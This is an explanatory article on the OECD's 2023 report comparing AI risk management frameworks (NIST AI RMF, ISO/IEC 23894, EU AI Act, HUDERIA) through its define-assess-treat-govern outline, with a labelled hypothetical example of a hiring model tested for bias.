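# The OECD's 2023 Report on Common Guideposts for Interoperability in AI Risk Management

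## Why the OECD compared AI risk frameworks, 2019 to mid-2023

*Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* is a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, use it for economic research and to agree on common policy standards. The OECD published it on 7 November 2023 as No. 5 in the series OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. The report compares leading AI risk management frameworks, meaning the laws, standards and guides that set out how organisations should find, judge and reduce the harms an AI system may cause. Its main finding is that the frameworks all follow a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent process, though some of their elements differ.

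The OECD summarizes that process in four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. It settled on these steps about a year before the report came out. Its interest in a common outline came from two standards it already had.

### The AI Principles and the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises

OECD ministers adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019, following preparatory work by an expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and academia. The OECD (2024) told its governing Council that the principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI and became the basis for the G20's own AI principles a month later. Five of the ten principles are recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. The other five concern the values that AI should serve. They call for AI to benefit people and the planet, respect human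 rights and fairness, produce results that people can understand, and be robust, secure and safe. They also call for accountability. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD, including Brazil and Singapore, had also signed up. The principles are not legally binding. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, an OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to try to carry out.

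Accountability is the principle that leads to risk management. It holds that "AI actors" (the OECD's term for those involved in an AI system's life, from developers to operators) should answer for the system's proper functioning according to their role, the context and their ability to act. This principle is hard to apply on its own. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model cannot answer for the model's training as the supplier can, and neither can show much accountability without a record of the harms it looked for and what it did about them, which risk management produces. In 2019 the OECD put its text on risk management under robustness, security and safety, but in its 2024 review it proposed moving the text to accountability as the most appropriate place.

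The OECD adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct in 1976. They are voluntary recommendations to companies, and they cover human rights, labour, the environment, bribery, disclosure and consumer interests. Their central recommendation is due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for harms linked to its operations, products and business relationships. Because business relationships are included, a company can face a complaint over its dealings with another firm. *Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper of February 2025, gives the example of a Swiss bank accused of failing to carry out human rights due diligence on its relationship with a Chinese surveillance technology company.

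The OECD intended its AI Principles to complement its existing standards, including those on responsible business conduct. In *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, slides from a December 2022 talk, the OECD official Karine Perset (2022) made the practical case for joining the two. Businesses needed consistent guidance endorsed by governments, and the Guidelines already had the backing of some 50 countries and a way of settling disputes. Perset called this "high returns for minimal effort". The OECD was recommending its own instrument, but the point about reuse is fair, because a new body of AI rules would have started with none of this in place.

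### What interoperability means

The general international standard ISO 31000 defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". The OECD quotes this definition in the glossary of its 2026 due diligence guidance and notes that other risk frameworks usually refer to it or adapt it. In the bank example, the system compares an applicant's profile and past loans with those of similar people and produces a score. To manage the risks, the bank would ask who could be harmed (perhaps applicants who score low because banks rarely lent to people like them before), how likely and how serious that harm is, what to change, and who will check again next year.

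Interoperability is a term from computing, where it means that separate systems can exchange data and work together. OECD staff took its policy meaning from the rules on moving personal data across borders. Celine Caira (2023) quoted a 2021 OECD definition in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, slides for a meeting of the Internet Governance Forum's policy network on AI on 18 July 2023. It defines interoperability as "the ability of various privacy regimes, or legal frameworks, to work together", so that data can flow between countries while keeping consistent protection. Another OECD text in the same slides describes it as "a pragmatic arrangement to promote policy coherence" at a time of shifting rules. Applied to risk management, the idea is that work a company does under one framework should be usable under another, while the frameworks stay different.

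Harmonisation goes further than interoperability because governments replace their differing rules with a common one. Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own rules but accept each other's approvals, so a company whose product has passed in one country can sell it in the other without a second check. Interoperability in the OECD's sense requires neither. If the supplier of the credit model has tested it for bias under an American framework, it could give the same results to a European authority, which would still judge them by European law and might find them inadequate. Interoperability is easier for governments to accept because none of them has to give up a rule, but keeping separate rules also limits how much a company can save.

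### The cost argument

The OECD's main argument for interoperability was that it would save money. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, which prepared the comparison, warned on its web page that if frameworks multiply without working together, organisations may find trustworthy AI harder and more expensive to put into practice, which would leave it "less effective and less enforceable". In the abstract of the November report, the OECD wrote that interoperability would improve efficiency and reduce the costs of enforcement and compliance.

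A company that sells one AI system in five markets, each with its own risk framework, might have to assess the same risk five times in different terms, and regulators would struggle to read an assessment written for another framework. The expert group did not estimate the costs in its statement, and the possible saving depends on how much of the work is duplicated. A good translation between frameworks removes most of the extra cost where they use different words for the same task, but the company still has to do any work that only one of them requires. The strength of the argument therefore depended on how far the frameworks overlap, which the comparison could establish.

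Drafts are easier to align than laws in force, and the expert group also wanted frameworks to fit together "ideally ahead of their implementation". Perset told her audience in December 2022 that the time to do this was now. Two months later, in a webinar covered by Biometric Update's *AI risk management evolves now it has to interoperate*, she said the various bodies were "very much going in the same direction", while pointing to the number of regional, national and international initiatives.

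Some of those bodies had already begun to match their documents in pairs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several such tables, or crosswalks, among its *Crosswalk Documents*. Two date from 26 January 2023. One matches NIST's AI framework to the final draft of an international standard, and the other relates NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the OECD Principles, the proposed EU AI Act and two US government documents. Pairwise matching becomes laborious as the number of frameworks grows, because *n* frameworks need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, or 28 for eight frameworks. A new edition of any framework also puts its tables out of date (NIST now marks the first of those two crosswalks as superseded). The OECD instead matched each framework to a single common outline, which takes eight tables for eight frameworks. This loses some detail, since two provisions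 can fall under the same heading and still require different things.

### The frameworks as they stood in 2023

*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on quality management for high-risk AI, cites the OECD's comparison page by page and names three of the frameworks in it: the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 23894 and Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) summarises its four functions: Govern applies across the whole organisation, Map identifies the contexts of use and the risks, Measure collects evidence, and Manage carries out steps to address the risks.

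The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on AI risk management, in 2023. It is also voluntary, and organisations use it alongside ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from 2018. According to the OECD's online catalogue, the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 follow those of ISO 31000 and add material specific to AI, and its annexes cover common AI-related objectives and sources of risk. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) groups ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety, as general advice for any field or technology.

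Unlike the other frameworks, the EU AI Act was going to be binding law. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but the EU did not adopt it until June 2024, so the OECD's comparison used the draft as it stood in 2023.

The expert group had planned to cover more than these three. Its list included frameworks from ISO, NIST, the EU and its standards bodies, the OECD itself, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the Council of Europe and UNESCO. The finished comparison may not have included all of them, but three of these organizations' documents matter for what follows.

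The OECD's own contribution was its 2018 Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct, a voluntary manual for putting the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises into practice. By 2021, the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, had completed IEEE 7000-2021, "Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design", a voluntary standard for design teams. In 2023, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was still drafting its treaty on AI and HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

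### Where the four steps came from

Andrew Wyckoff (2022) set out an early version of the common outline in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, the slides from a talk on 22 March 2022. Its five steps were define, assess, mitigate, monitor and assure ("DAMMA"). Organisations were to go through all five at each stage of an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and data collection to deployment and use. Wyckoff presented the scheme as the OECD's next step towards international interoperability in risk assessment and proposed to draw on work in the EU, the United States and ISO.

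By the end of 2022 there were four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. Digital Watch's *Realizing trustworthy AI through stakeholder collaboration* (2022) lists them in its account of a workshop on 29 November, and a week later Perset showed them under the heading "high level AI risk management interoperability framework". The OECD then published them in full in *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), dated 23 February. It identified them from ISO 31000, the NIST AI RMF, its own due diligence guidance "and others". NIST had released the final version of its framework only four weeks earlier, so the OECD had probably worked from drafts.

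The OECD kept the names "define" and "assess" from DAMMA but replaced "mitigate" with "treat", a wider term that also covers preventing a harm or stopping the activity that causes it. It moved monitoring into "govern", along with the duty to communicate, which had been part of "assure". "Govern" also includes building a culture of risk management inside the organisation, which DAMMA lacked. Audits and certificates, the rest of "assure", became tools for carrying out any of the steps.

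The November report therefore applied the four steps, which the February report had already set out. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page credits its diagram of the steps to the November report, but the glossary of the 2026 guidance traces them to the February one. The OECD had built its outline partly from the NIST AI RMF and ISO 31000, so it was almost inevitable that the NIST framework and an ISO standard modelled on ISO 31000 would fit it. The EU AI Act is a better test of the main finding, because the OECD does not name it among its sources for the steps.

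### The expert group's programme

The comparison was one part of a larger plan. In March 2022 the OECD had one expert group on classification and risk and another on tools and accountability; by December it had a single Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, in support of the governments' own Working Party on AI Governance. The group set itself five tasks:

1. Map existing and emerging standards, frameworks and guidelines to the four steps.
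2. Compare their concepts and terms one level further down, look for gaps, and propose common terminology where that would help.
3. Turn the analysis into good practice on due diligence for companies, covering the whole lifecycle of an AI system.
4. Study how well certification schemes align with the OECD's standards on AI and on responsible business conduct.
5. Build an interactive online tool with which organisations could compare frameworks and find methods for each step.

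The November report is part of the work on the first two tasks. Its title also draws on the plan, since Caira's July 2023 slides give the goal of all five tasks as enabling interoperability "by identifying common guideposts". By then, Caira could report a first result from the mapping, which was that the key frameworks generally aligned with the four steps and that most of the differences between them concerned the "govern" step.

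## November 2023: the steps the frameworks share

The November report compares documents by matching their provisions to the four steps. For instance, a clause about choosing safeguards would go under "treat", next to similar clauses from other frameworks. In a 2025 summary, the OECD wrote that it had looked at similarities and differences in the frameworks' scope, target audience and requirements.

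The OECD compared the text of the frameworks, which can show that they include similar steps for companies but not whether companies take those steps or whether fewer people are harmed as a result. To find that out, researchers would have to follow firms that use a framework and comparable firms that do not, and count something like wrongful loan refusals at each.

### What "functionally equivalent" means

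In the report's abstract, the OECD calls the frameworks' process "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent". In its 2025 summary, it wrote that the frameworks may differ in the order of operations, the audience, the range of risks and the terminology, but "generally seek to achieve the same outcomes" through roughly the same process. It described those outcomes as responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI. Almost any AI framework would have these aims, so the finding about the process is more informative.

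Two provisions are functionally equivalent if they do the same job, even under different names or in different places. For example, monitoring is a distinct step in ISO 31000 but part of a broader step on internal governance in the NIST AI RMF. The OECD nonetheless treats the two as generally equivalent in the glossary of its 2026 due diligence guidance. A company that checks every three months whether its safeguards still work does what both frameworks recommend.

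Two provisions can serve the same function without being legally interchangeable, since a law such as the EU AI Act may demand more evidence or a higher standard for the same task. The frameworks may also cover different risks, and companies that follow different frameworks may end up with systems that are not equally safe. The OECD's 2026 guidance lists related provisions in other frameworks, but the OECD warned that the list is "not an equivalency framework", since the scope and nature of the expectations may vary. It also told companies not to rely on the guidance as "a blueprint for compliance".

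### Define

In the define step, an organisation decides what to examine and how to judge the risks. The OECD's February 2023 report includes in this step the scope, context and criteria, the relevant AI principles, and the people involved at each phase of the system's lifecycle. The result is a written description of the system, its purpose and the people it may affect, and a statement of how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

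This step is called Map in NIST's framework, scope in ISO 31000 and identify in OECD due diligence. The OECD regards these as names for the same broad set of actions, but the frameworks differ in where a company starts. In NIST's Map, it starts with a particular AI system and considers its purpose and uses, its software and data, and its effects on individuals, groups and society. In OECD due diligence, it starts with its whole business, including its suppliers and customers, and looks for the areas where serious risks are most likely. A company with 40 AI systems would use the OECD step to decide which to examine first.

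Map also has categories and subcategories. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists a category for classifying the AI system and a subcategory for deciding on risk tolerances and writing them down.

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 job applications a year and has built an AI system to screen them. (The figures are invented.) Recruiters read only the applications that the system passes. The firm knows that 2,000 of its applicants have a gap of a year or more in their work history, often because they were caring for someone, and suspects that the system may treat them unfairly. Sorting CVs is also one of the OECD's examples of uses that leading frameworks may class as high-risk, so the firm decides on a full assessment.

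The firm then decides that, among qualified applicants, the rate of wrongful rejection in one group should be no more than 1.5 times the rate in the other. It should choose this limit before it sees any test results, or it will be tempted to pick one that the system already meets.

### Assess

The OECD describes assessment as finding risks, analysing how they could come about, and evaluating how likely and how severe they are. This produces a prioritised list of risks with supporting evidence. Other frameworks, including the NIST AI RMF, ISO 31000 and IEEE 7000, call this step measuring or evaluating. The scope of assessment varies slightly between frameworks. An assessment might test a system against objectives for trustworthy AI, look at risks to the company, or (in OECD due diligence) establish whether the company caused a harm, contributed to it or is linked to it through a business partner.

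Severity has three parts in the OECD's guidance. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how far it reaches, and irremediability is how hard it would be to restore people to the situation they were in before the harm.

The hiring firm runs its system on last year's 10,000 applications. Recruiters had already read these in full and judged 3,000 applicants to be qualified, 600 with a gap in their work history and 2,400 without. The system rejects 120 qualified people from each group, which is 20% of those with a gap and 5% of those without. The first rate is four times the second and far above the firm's limit. The difference would not be visible in the overall error rate of 8% (240 of 3,000). At the 5% rate, the system would have rejected only 30 qualified people with gaps, so the disparity leads to 90 more wrongful rejections a year.

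These figures depend on the recruiters' judgement. If the recruiters were too hard on people with gaps, some qualified applicants are missing from the 600 and the true harm is larger. The firm also needs to know the cause, and it finds that the system learned from past hiring decisions, in which few people with gaps got jobs, and now treats a gap as a sign of a weak candidate.

Losing a chance at a job is a serious harm, though less grave than a longer prison sentence, which is one of the OECD's examples of a harm of significant scale. The lost chance is also hard to restore once someone else has the job. The February 2023 report recommends looking at risks at the individual, aggregate and societal levels because small risks can add up. Ninety lost chances at one firm may be a modest number, but if most employers in an industry used the same system, people with employment gaps could be shut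 out of the whole industry.

### Treat

An organisation can treat a risk by ceasing the activity, preventing the harm or mitigating it. The OECD recommends a response in proportion to the likelihood and scope of the risk. The organisation should produce a plan and, later, evidence of whether the plan worked.

In the NIST AI RMF this step is Manage. In OECD due diligence it is "cease, prevent and mitigate", and what a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes a harm should stop causing it, while one only linked to the harm through a business partner should use its influence over that partner. The OECD considers Manage generally consistent with its own recommendations. The match is weaker for two responses that NIST allows, transferring a risk and accepting it. If the hiring firm bought insurance against discrimination claims, it would transfer its own financial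 risk, but the 90 applicants would be no better off. This has to do with a difference in whose risk each framework addresses.

The firm could stop using the system or have recruiters read every rejected application from someone with an employment gap. Instead, it removes employment gaps from the data and retrains the system. On the same 3,000 qualified applicants, the new version wrongly rejects 48 people with gaps (8%) and 144 without (6%). The first rate is now about 1.3 times the second, within the limit, and total wrongful rejections fall from 240 to 192.

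With the fix, 24 more people without gaps lose out. The OECD suggests that companies weigh a mitigation against other risks it might create, and here the firm has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable and record why. It should also repeat the test on applications it did not use to choose the fix. The system may still be able to infer a gap from other details, such as the dates of past jobs, and a fix often looks better on the data used to choose it.

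### Govern

The govern step continues throughout the other three and includes work such as monitoring and keeping records. The hiring firm might make one manager responsible for the system and repeat the test every quarter. If the rate for people with gaps rose back to 15%, the firm would return to the assess step and look for the cause.

The steps therefore form a loop, with the results of each feeding into the others. Article 9 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), similarly describes risk management for high-risk systems as "a continuous iterative process" throughout their lifecycle. ISO/IEC 23894 includes an example of how to match risk management to the phases of an AI system's life, according to the OECD's catalogue entry on the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026).

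### The steps in four frameworks

The table matches the four steps to provisions in four frameworks. The step names in the first column come from the November report. All other entries come from the glossary and the lists of related provisions in the OECD's 2026 guidance. The AI Act's article numbers refer to the adopted law, not the 2023 draft.

| Step (2023 report) | NIST AI RMF (2026 match) | ISO/IEC 23894 (2026 match) | EU AI Act (2026 match) | HUDERIA (2026 match) |
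|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Clause 6.3: scope, context, criteria | Article 9(2), jointly with assess | Context-based risk analysis and impact assessment, jointly with assess |
| Assess | Measure | Clause 6.4: risk assessment | Article 9(2), jointly with define | Context-based risk analysis and impact assessment, jointly with define |
| Treat | Manage 1–4, Map 1 | Clause 6.5: risk treatment | Articles 9(2)(d) and 9(4)–(5) | Impact mitigation plan, access to remedies |
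| Govern | Govern; also Measure 1 and 4, Manage 4 | Clauses 5.1–5.4 (organisation), 6.6 (monitoring), 6.7 (reporting) | Articles 9(1)–(3), 13, 17(1) and 72 | Workflow, iterative requirements, stakeholder engagement process |

The 2026 guidance divides the process differently from the 2023 report. It combines "define" and "assess" in one step, so the AI Act and HUDERIA each have a joint entry for both steps in the table. It also splits "govern" into separate steps for policies, tracking and communication, and the last row combines their entries. The table omits some of the AI Act provisions on the OECD's lists, such as those for general-purpose models.

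NIST's Measure function appears in two rows because the OECD placed it differently in two parts of the same guidance. The glossary matches Measure to "assess", but the lists of provisions put parts of it under tracking results and none of it under identifying and assessing risks. Both placements are reasonable, since a company can measure a system's errors before and after release. But they show how much such a table depends on judgement, so a company should use it to find provisions and then read them.

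The AI Act is the better test of the 2023 finding, and it fits the "assess" and "treat" steps well. Article 9(2) requires providers to identify, analyse and evaluate known and foreseeable risks, and the OECD matches Article 9(2)(d) to treatment. The Act fits the "define" step less closely because EU lawmakers have already listed high-risk uses in an annex, whereas under the NIST AI RMF an organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

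The OECD made all these matches itself, and other people have made more detailed ones. For example, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) aims to reconcile the NIST AI RMF, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in a single taxonomy.

### Which records the firm could reuse

The hiring firm ends the process with four records: a description of the system with its limit on unequal error rates, a test report, a comparison of results before and after the fix, and a log of quarterly checks. Most of them are useful under all four frameworks. The test report, for instance, could support the firm's work under NIST's Measure function and clause 6.4 of the ISO standard, and serve as evidence for the risk evaluation in Article 9(2) of the AI Act and for HUDERIA's impact assessment. The before-and-after comparison could support the firm's work under the provisions on risk treatment.

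Some of the work would not carry over. The firm chose the limit of 1.5 itself, and a European authority would not have to accept it. *From Data to Wisdom* says the Act's duties for systems on its list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, so the firm would have until then to find out what the law requires. HUDERIA also includes a process for engaging stakeholders, but none of the firm's four records contains anything from the applicants.

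Suppose the testing takes 100 hours and writing up the results takes 10 hours for each of four frameworks. Repeating the tests for each framework would take 440 hours in total, while testing once and reusing the results would take 140. If one framework also called for 60 hours of consultation with applicants, the totals would be 500 and 200. Either way, testing once saves 300 hours, but only if each framework's users and regulators accept the same tests.

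## Where the frameworks differ, from the 2023 finding to 2026

Most of the differences the OECD found between frameworks concern the "govern" step. Caira reported this in July 2023, and the OECD repeated it in its 2025 summary of the November report, without a count or examples. The OECD's "govern" step covers much more than who should be in charge, so the finding does not imply that the frameworks agree on how to handle a risk. Some of the largest differences between frameworks also do not belong to any one step.

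### The four parts of "govern"

In February 2023, the OECD listed four kinds of work that the step combines: building a culture of risk management, monitoring and review, documentation, and communication and consultation.

Nearly every framework has something on culture and leadership. In its 2026 guidance, the OECD lists related provisions on policies, oversight and responsibilities for each of 18 frameworks, but the entries are very uneven. For the NIST AI RMF, it lists the whole Govern function. For IEEE 7000, it lists the clauses on key roles and on exploring a system's context, which have more to do with a design project than with a whole company. For the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, it lists two articles, on terms and conditions and on codes of conduct, neither of which requires a company to make anyone responsible for AI risk.

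ISO/IEC 23894 has a clause on monitoring and review, and Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after selling them. The OECD calls this work tracking in its due diligence framework. It describes companies tracking periodically, sometimes through independent audits, and checking whether measures involving their business partners are working.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specific records. These include technical documentation and logs, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison of three frameworks by technical program manager Vinod Dhiman. ISO/IEC 23894 also has a clause on recording and reporting, but the standard is voluntary guidance.

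The frameworks differ mainly in who takes part in communication and consultation. The AI Act requires providers to give information to deployers, the organisations that use a system. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, this duty helps the bank understand the model but gives the loan applicant no information. HUDERIA has a process for engaging stakeholders. In its 2026 guidance, the OECD suggests that companies consult potentially affected people before and during a project, and regularly involve workers and trade unions.

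### How NIST sorts the same work

NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 is a useful check on the OECD's categories because it sorts the ISO standard's clauses by NIST's own four functions. The table pairs each part of the OECD's "govern" step with the ISO clauses on the same subject and gives the function NIST assigned to those clauses.

| Part of the OECD's "govern" | Clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST function |
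|---|---|---|
| Risk culture and leadership | 5.2 (leadership and commitment), 5.3 (integration), 5.4 (design) | Govern; 5.4.1, on the organisation's context, also under Map |
| Monitoring and review | 6.6 | Measure and Manage |
| Documentation | 6.7 (recording and reporting) | Map, Measure and Manage |
| Communication and consultation | 5.4.5 (establishing it), 6.2 (the process itself) | Govern for 5.4.5; no match for 6.2 |

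NIST puts leadership under Govern, as the OECD does, but puts monitoring and record-keeping under other functions. It had done so before the OECD published the four steps in full. The draft version, NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), is dated 26 January 2023 and puts both in the same places.

The OECD, by contrast, counts monitoring in the NIST framework as part of internal governance. Both descriptions may be right if governance covers deciding who will check a system and how often, while Measure and Manage cover the checking itself. But the choice affects which category a difference between frameworks is counted under. If one framework calls for a check every three months and another leaves the timing open, the difference falls under "govern" in the OECD's outline. It would fall under Measure or Manage in NIST's functions, and under "monitor" in the OECD's five-step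 scheme of 2022.

The finding therefore depends partly on where the OECD drew its categories. A step that combines four kinds of work will show more differences than a narrower one, even if the frameworks differ no more on each kind. The differences in leadership would remain under either scheme, since NIST and the OECD both treat leadership as governance. Consultation is harder to judge because the two organizations map it differently. NIST notes that clause 6.2 of the ISO standard, on communication and consultation, does not map to its framework, but the OECD counts engaging with affected stakeholders among the actions that NIST expects under Manage. The gap may therefore be smaller than it appears in the crosswalk.

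The finding is still a reasonable guide to where a company that already uses one framework will have extra work if it adopts another. The company should expect to spend more time on responsibilities, records and consultation than on a new way of testing its systems. The finding is much weaker evidence that the frameworks otherwise agree, because comparing them step by step can miss a difference that affects all four steps, such as how they define "risk".

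### What counts as a risk

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises define risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society. The OECD calls this an "outward-facing approach", because it concerns harm to others and leaves out the company's own losses. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, societal or economic, and must affect public interests or fundamental rights that EU law protects.

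NIST also combines probability with the size of the consequences, but it follows ISO 31000 in counting good consequences as well as bad ones. In a hypothetical case, a bank's new credit-scoring model approves 500 creditworthy people whom the old model would have refused, and refuses 50 such people whom the old model would have approved. NIST would include both results in the risk analysis, the first as an opportunity and the second as a threat. Under the Guidelines, the risk is the harm to the 50, and the gain for the 500 does not reduce it. NIST does not tell the bank to subtract one from the other, but if the bank reported only a net gain of 450, it would leave out the harm that OECD due diligence is meant to find.

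The frameworks can also lead a company to rank the same harms differently. If it scores severity from 1 to 100 and multiplies by probability, a 50% chance of a harm with severity 2 and a 1% chance of a harm with severity 100 both score 1. Neither NIST's definition of risk nor the AI Act's requires this multiplication, though it is an obvious way to combine the two. If the rarer harm is permanent, a company following OECD due diligence has a reason to deal with it first, unless its scores already account for permanence. The OECD also expects the company to show that it is considering and monitoring both risks.

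The frameworks also differ in who decides that a risk is high. The organisation decides under the NIST AI RMF, while under the AI Act it is mainly lawmakers, through their list of high-risk uses. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list, so a bank's model for doing this is legally high-risk even if the bank has good evidence that it does little harm. Dhiman cites critics who argue that such categories may misjudge risk and are a poor fit for general-purpose AI. A clear advantage of a list is that a company cannot avoid the law's duties by understating its own risks.

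### Harm through business partners

The OECD says the key difference between due diligence and the related terms in other frameworks is that due diligence explicitly includes business relationships. The OECD's own Guidelines include them, as do the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for states and companies.

The OECD's 2026 guidance uses invented cases to distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it through a partner. In one, a company developing an AI system to detect a form of skin cancer buys labelled images from a supplier. The supplier's workers look at thousands of images, some graphic, and many report harm to their mental health, but the supplier gives them no support. According to the OECD, the developer is directly linked to this harm, though it neither caused it nor contributed to it, and should use its influence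 over the supplier. If it keeps buying the images and does nothing, its link may become a contribution over time.

In another case, a company sells a worker-monitoring system to a customer that has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. The customer uses the system to identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The OECD considers that the seller contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the product lacked safeguards, and the customer had a reported record of similar abuses. The seller also provides the system to an academic institution for a productivity study, and the institution secretly uses it on its own staff. The OECD does not consider the seller to have contributed in this case, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect misuse.

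Testing the product would not reveal most of this. The skin cancer system could be accurate for every group of patients even if the people who labelled its images were unwell. The AI Act gives duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but Dhiman notes that it ties these duties to placing a system on the market and using it. Due diligence also covers earlier stages, including the work of data labellers and hardware manufacturers.

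It covers investors too. In 2023 Norway's wealth fund, which then held $1.4 trillion, announced it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to demonstrate accountability, risk management and due diligence in line with the OECD's AI Principles and Guidelines. The OECD uses the fund as an example of how an investor can influence companies it does not run.

This wider reach takes more work, and a supplier of a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers. The OECD therefore allows companies with many business relationships to identify the general areas where harm is most significant and start there. A company that does this well may still miss a serious harm at a partner it ranked as a low priority.

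Frameworks can differ within a single jurisdiction. The EU has both the AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, and the OECD's 2026 guidance lists Articles 7 to 9 of the directive alongside the Act. A comparison that included only the AI Act would make EU law look narrower than it is.

### Dhiman's objection to matching provisions

In his August 2026 paper, Dhiman criticizes crosswalks, common among practitioners, that match provisions of the AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and imply that the three are largely interchangeable. He calls these tables "incomplete and, in places, misleading" and argues that they hide three differences no table can remove: the frameworks' legal status, what they govern, and their concept of risk.

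The frameworks differ in what they govern. ISO/IEC 42001, which came out a month after the OECD's report, has 38 controls for how an organisation manages AI. Accredited bodies can certify companies against it, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them, so certification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to comply with the Act. HUDERIA covers a system's effects on people's rights. The 2026 guidance lists all three under risk assessment, although a company would assess different things under each.

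The OECD's tables also obscure legal status in one small case, by listing HUDERIA and the Council of Europe's convention on AI in a joint entry. The convention binds the states that join it, while HUDERIA is only a method. The provisions in the entry come from HUDERIA, so a reader could mistake a treaty obligation for part of the method, or the reverse.

A defender of the OECD could reply that it claimed the frameworks share a common process, not that they impose equal obligations. In the abstract of the November report, the OECD acknowledges that "some elements may sometimes differ", and it warns against reading equivalence into its 2026 tables. This reply is convincing on legal status, because two companies can follow the same steps even if one would break the law by skipping them and the other would only depart from voluntary guidance.

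The reply is less complete on what the frameworks govern. A test report on one credit-scoring model is good evidence about that model but little evidence of how the bank manages its other systems, so two assessments can follow the same steps and produce evidence that only one framework's users need. The reply is weakest on the meaning of risk. The bank that reported a net gain of 450 and a bank that investigated the 50 wrongful refusals would both have completed the "assess" step, yet they could reach opposite conclusions about whether to change the model. In this case the frameworks share only an order of work, and "functionally equivalent" is too strong a term for that.

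A common order of work also won't cut costs unless companies can reuse their evidence. Despite his objection, Dhiman proposes that a company keep one set of controls and one body of evidence for all three frameworks, and he applies the idea to a credit-scoring system and a clinical decision-support system. Under his scheme, the company would still obtain legal conformity and voluntary certification separately, because neither can replace the other. The scheme is conceptual, and he acknowledges that no long-term field study has validated it.

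Dhiman and the OECD are therefore fairly close. Both expect companies to reuse evidence, and both warn that meeting one framework does not amount to meeting another. Dhiman's objection applies most strongly to tables that omit that warning.

### Changes to the frameworks since 2023

The AI Act, still a draft when the OECD compared it, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of its other provisions, including the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

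EU negotiators then agreed on a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Dhiman dates the agreement to 7 May 2026. The agreement moved the duties for the listed high-risk uses back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers to 2 August 2028. The package also added bans on AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026.

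According to Dhiman, the delay changed when the high-risk duties apply, but not what they require. Article 9 therefore still matches the OECD's steps. The contrast between binding and voluntary frameworks has changed for now, because a provider of a credit-scoring system does not yet have to follow Article 9. In December 2026, its risk management under the Act is still preparation, and it can use the NIST AI RMF or the ISO guidance for much of that work.

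The NIST AI RMF has remained voluntary, but its legal weight has varied. Colorado's original AI law let companies use the framework, like ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence against a claim. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The federal government promoted the framework through a 2023 executive order, which it rescinded in January 2025. Even so, Dhiman reports that US agencies and public buyers increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline.

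NIST also added a profile for generative AI to the framework in July 2024. The profile covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions, organised under the same four functions, so the OECD's matches at that level still work. By mid-2026 NIST was revising the base framework. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 is for version 1.0, and it would have to check the crosswalk again if the revision moves or rewrites the functions.

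The Council of Europe's convention dates from 2024, so the November 2023 report could have covered it only as a draft. Judging by the matches the OECD made in 2026, HUDERIA fits the common process, although it starts from people's rights, whereas the NIST AI RMF starts from an organisation and its systems.

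## From comparison to company guidance and G7 reporting, 2023 to 2026

After November 2023, the OECD wrote due diligence guidance for companies that develop or use AI and built a public reporting system for the G7. Both projects overlap with its comparison. The guidance cites the comparison and reuses the four steps. The reporting system came out of a separate G7 initiative on generative AI, although G7 ministers had praised the OECD's mapping of frameworks months before the comparison appeared.

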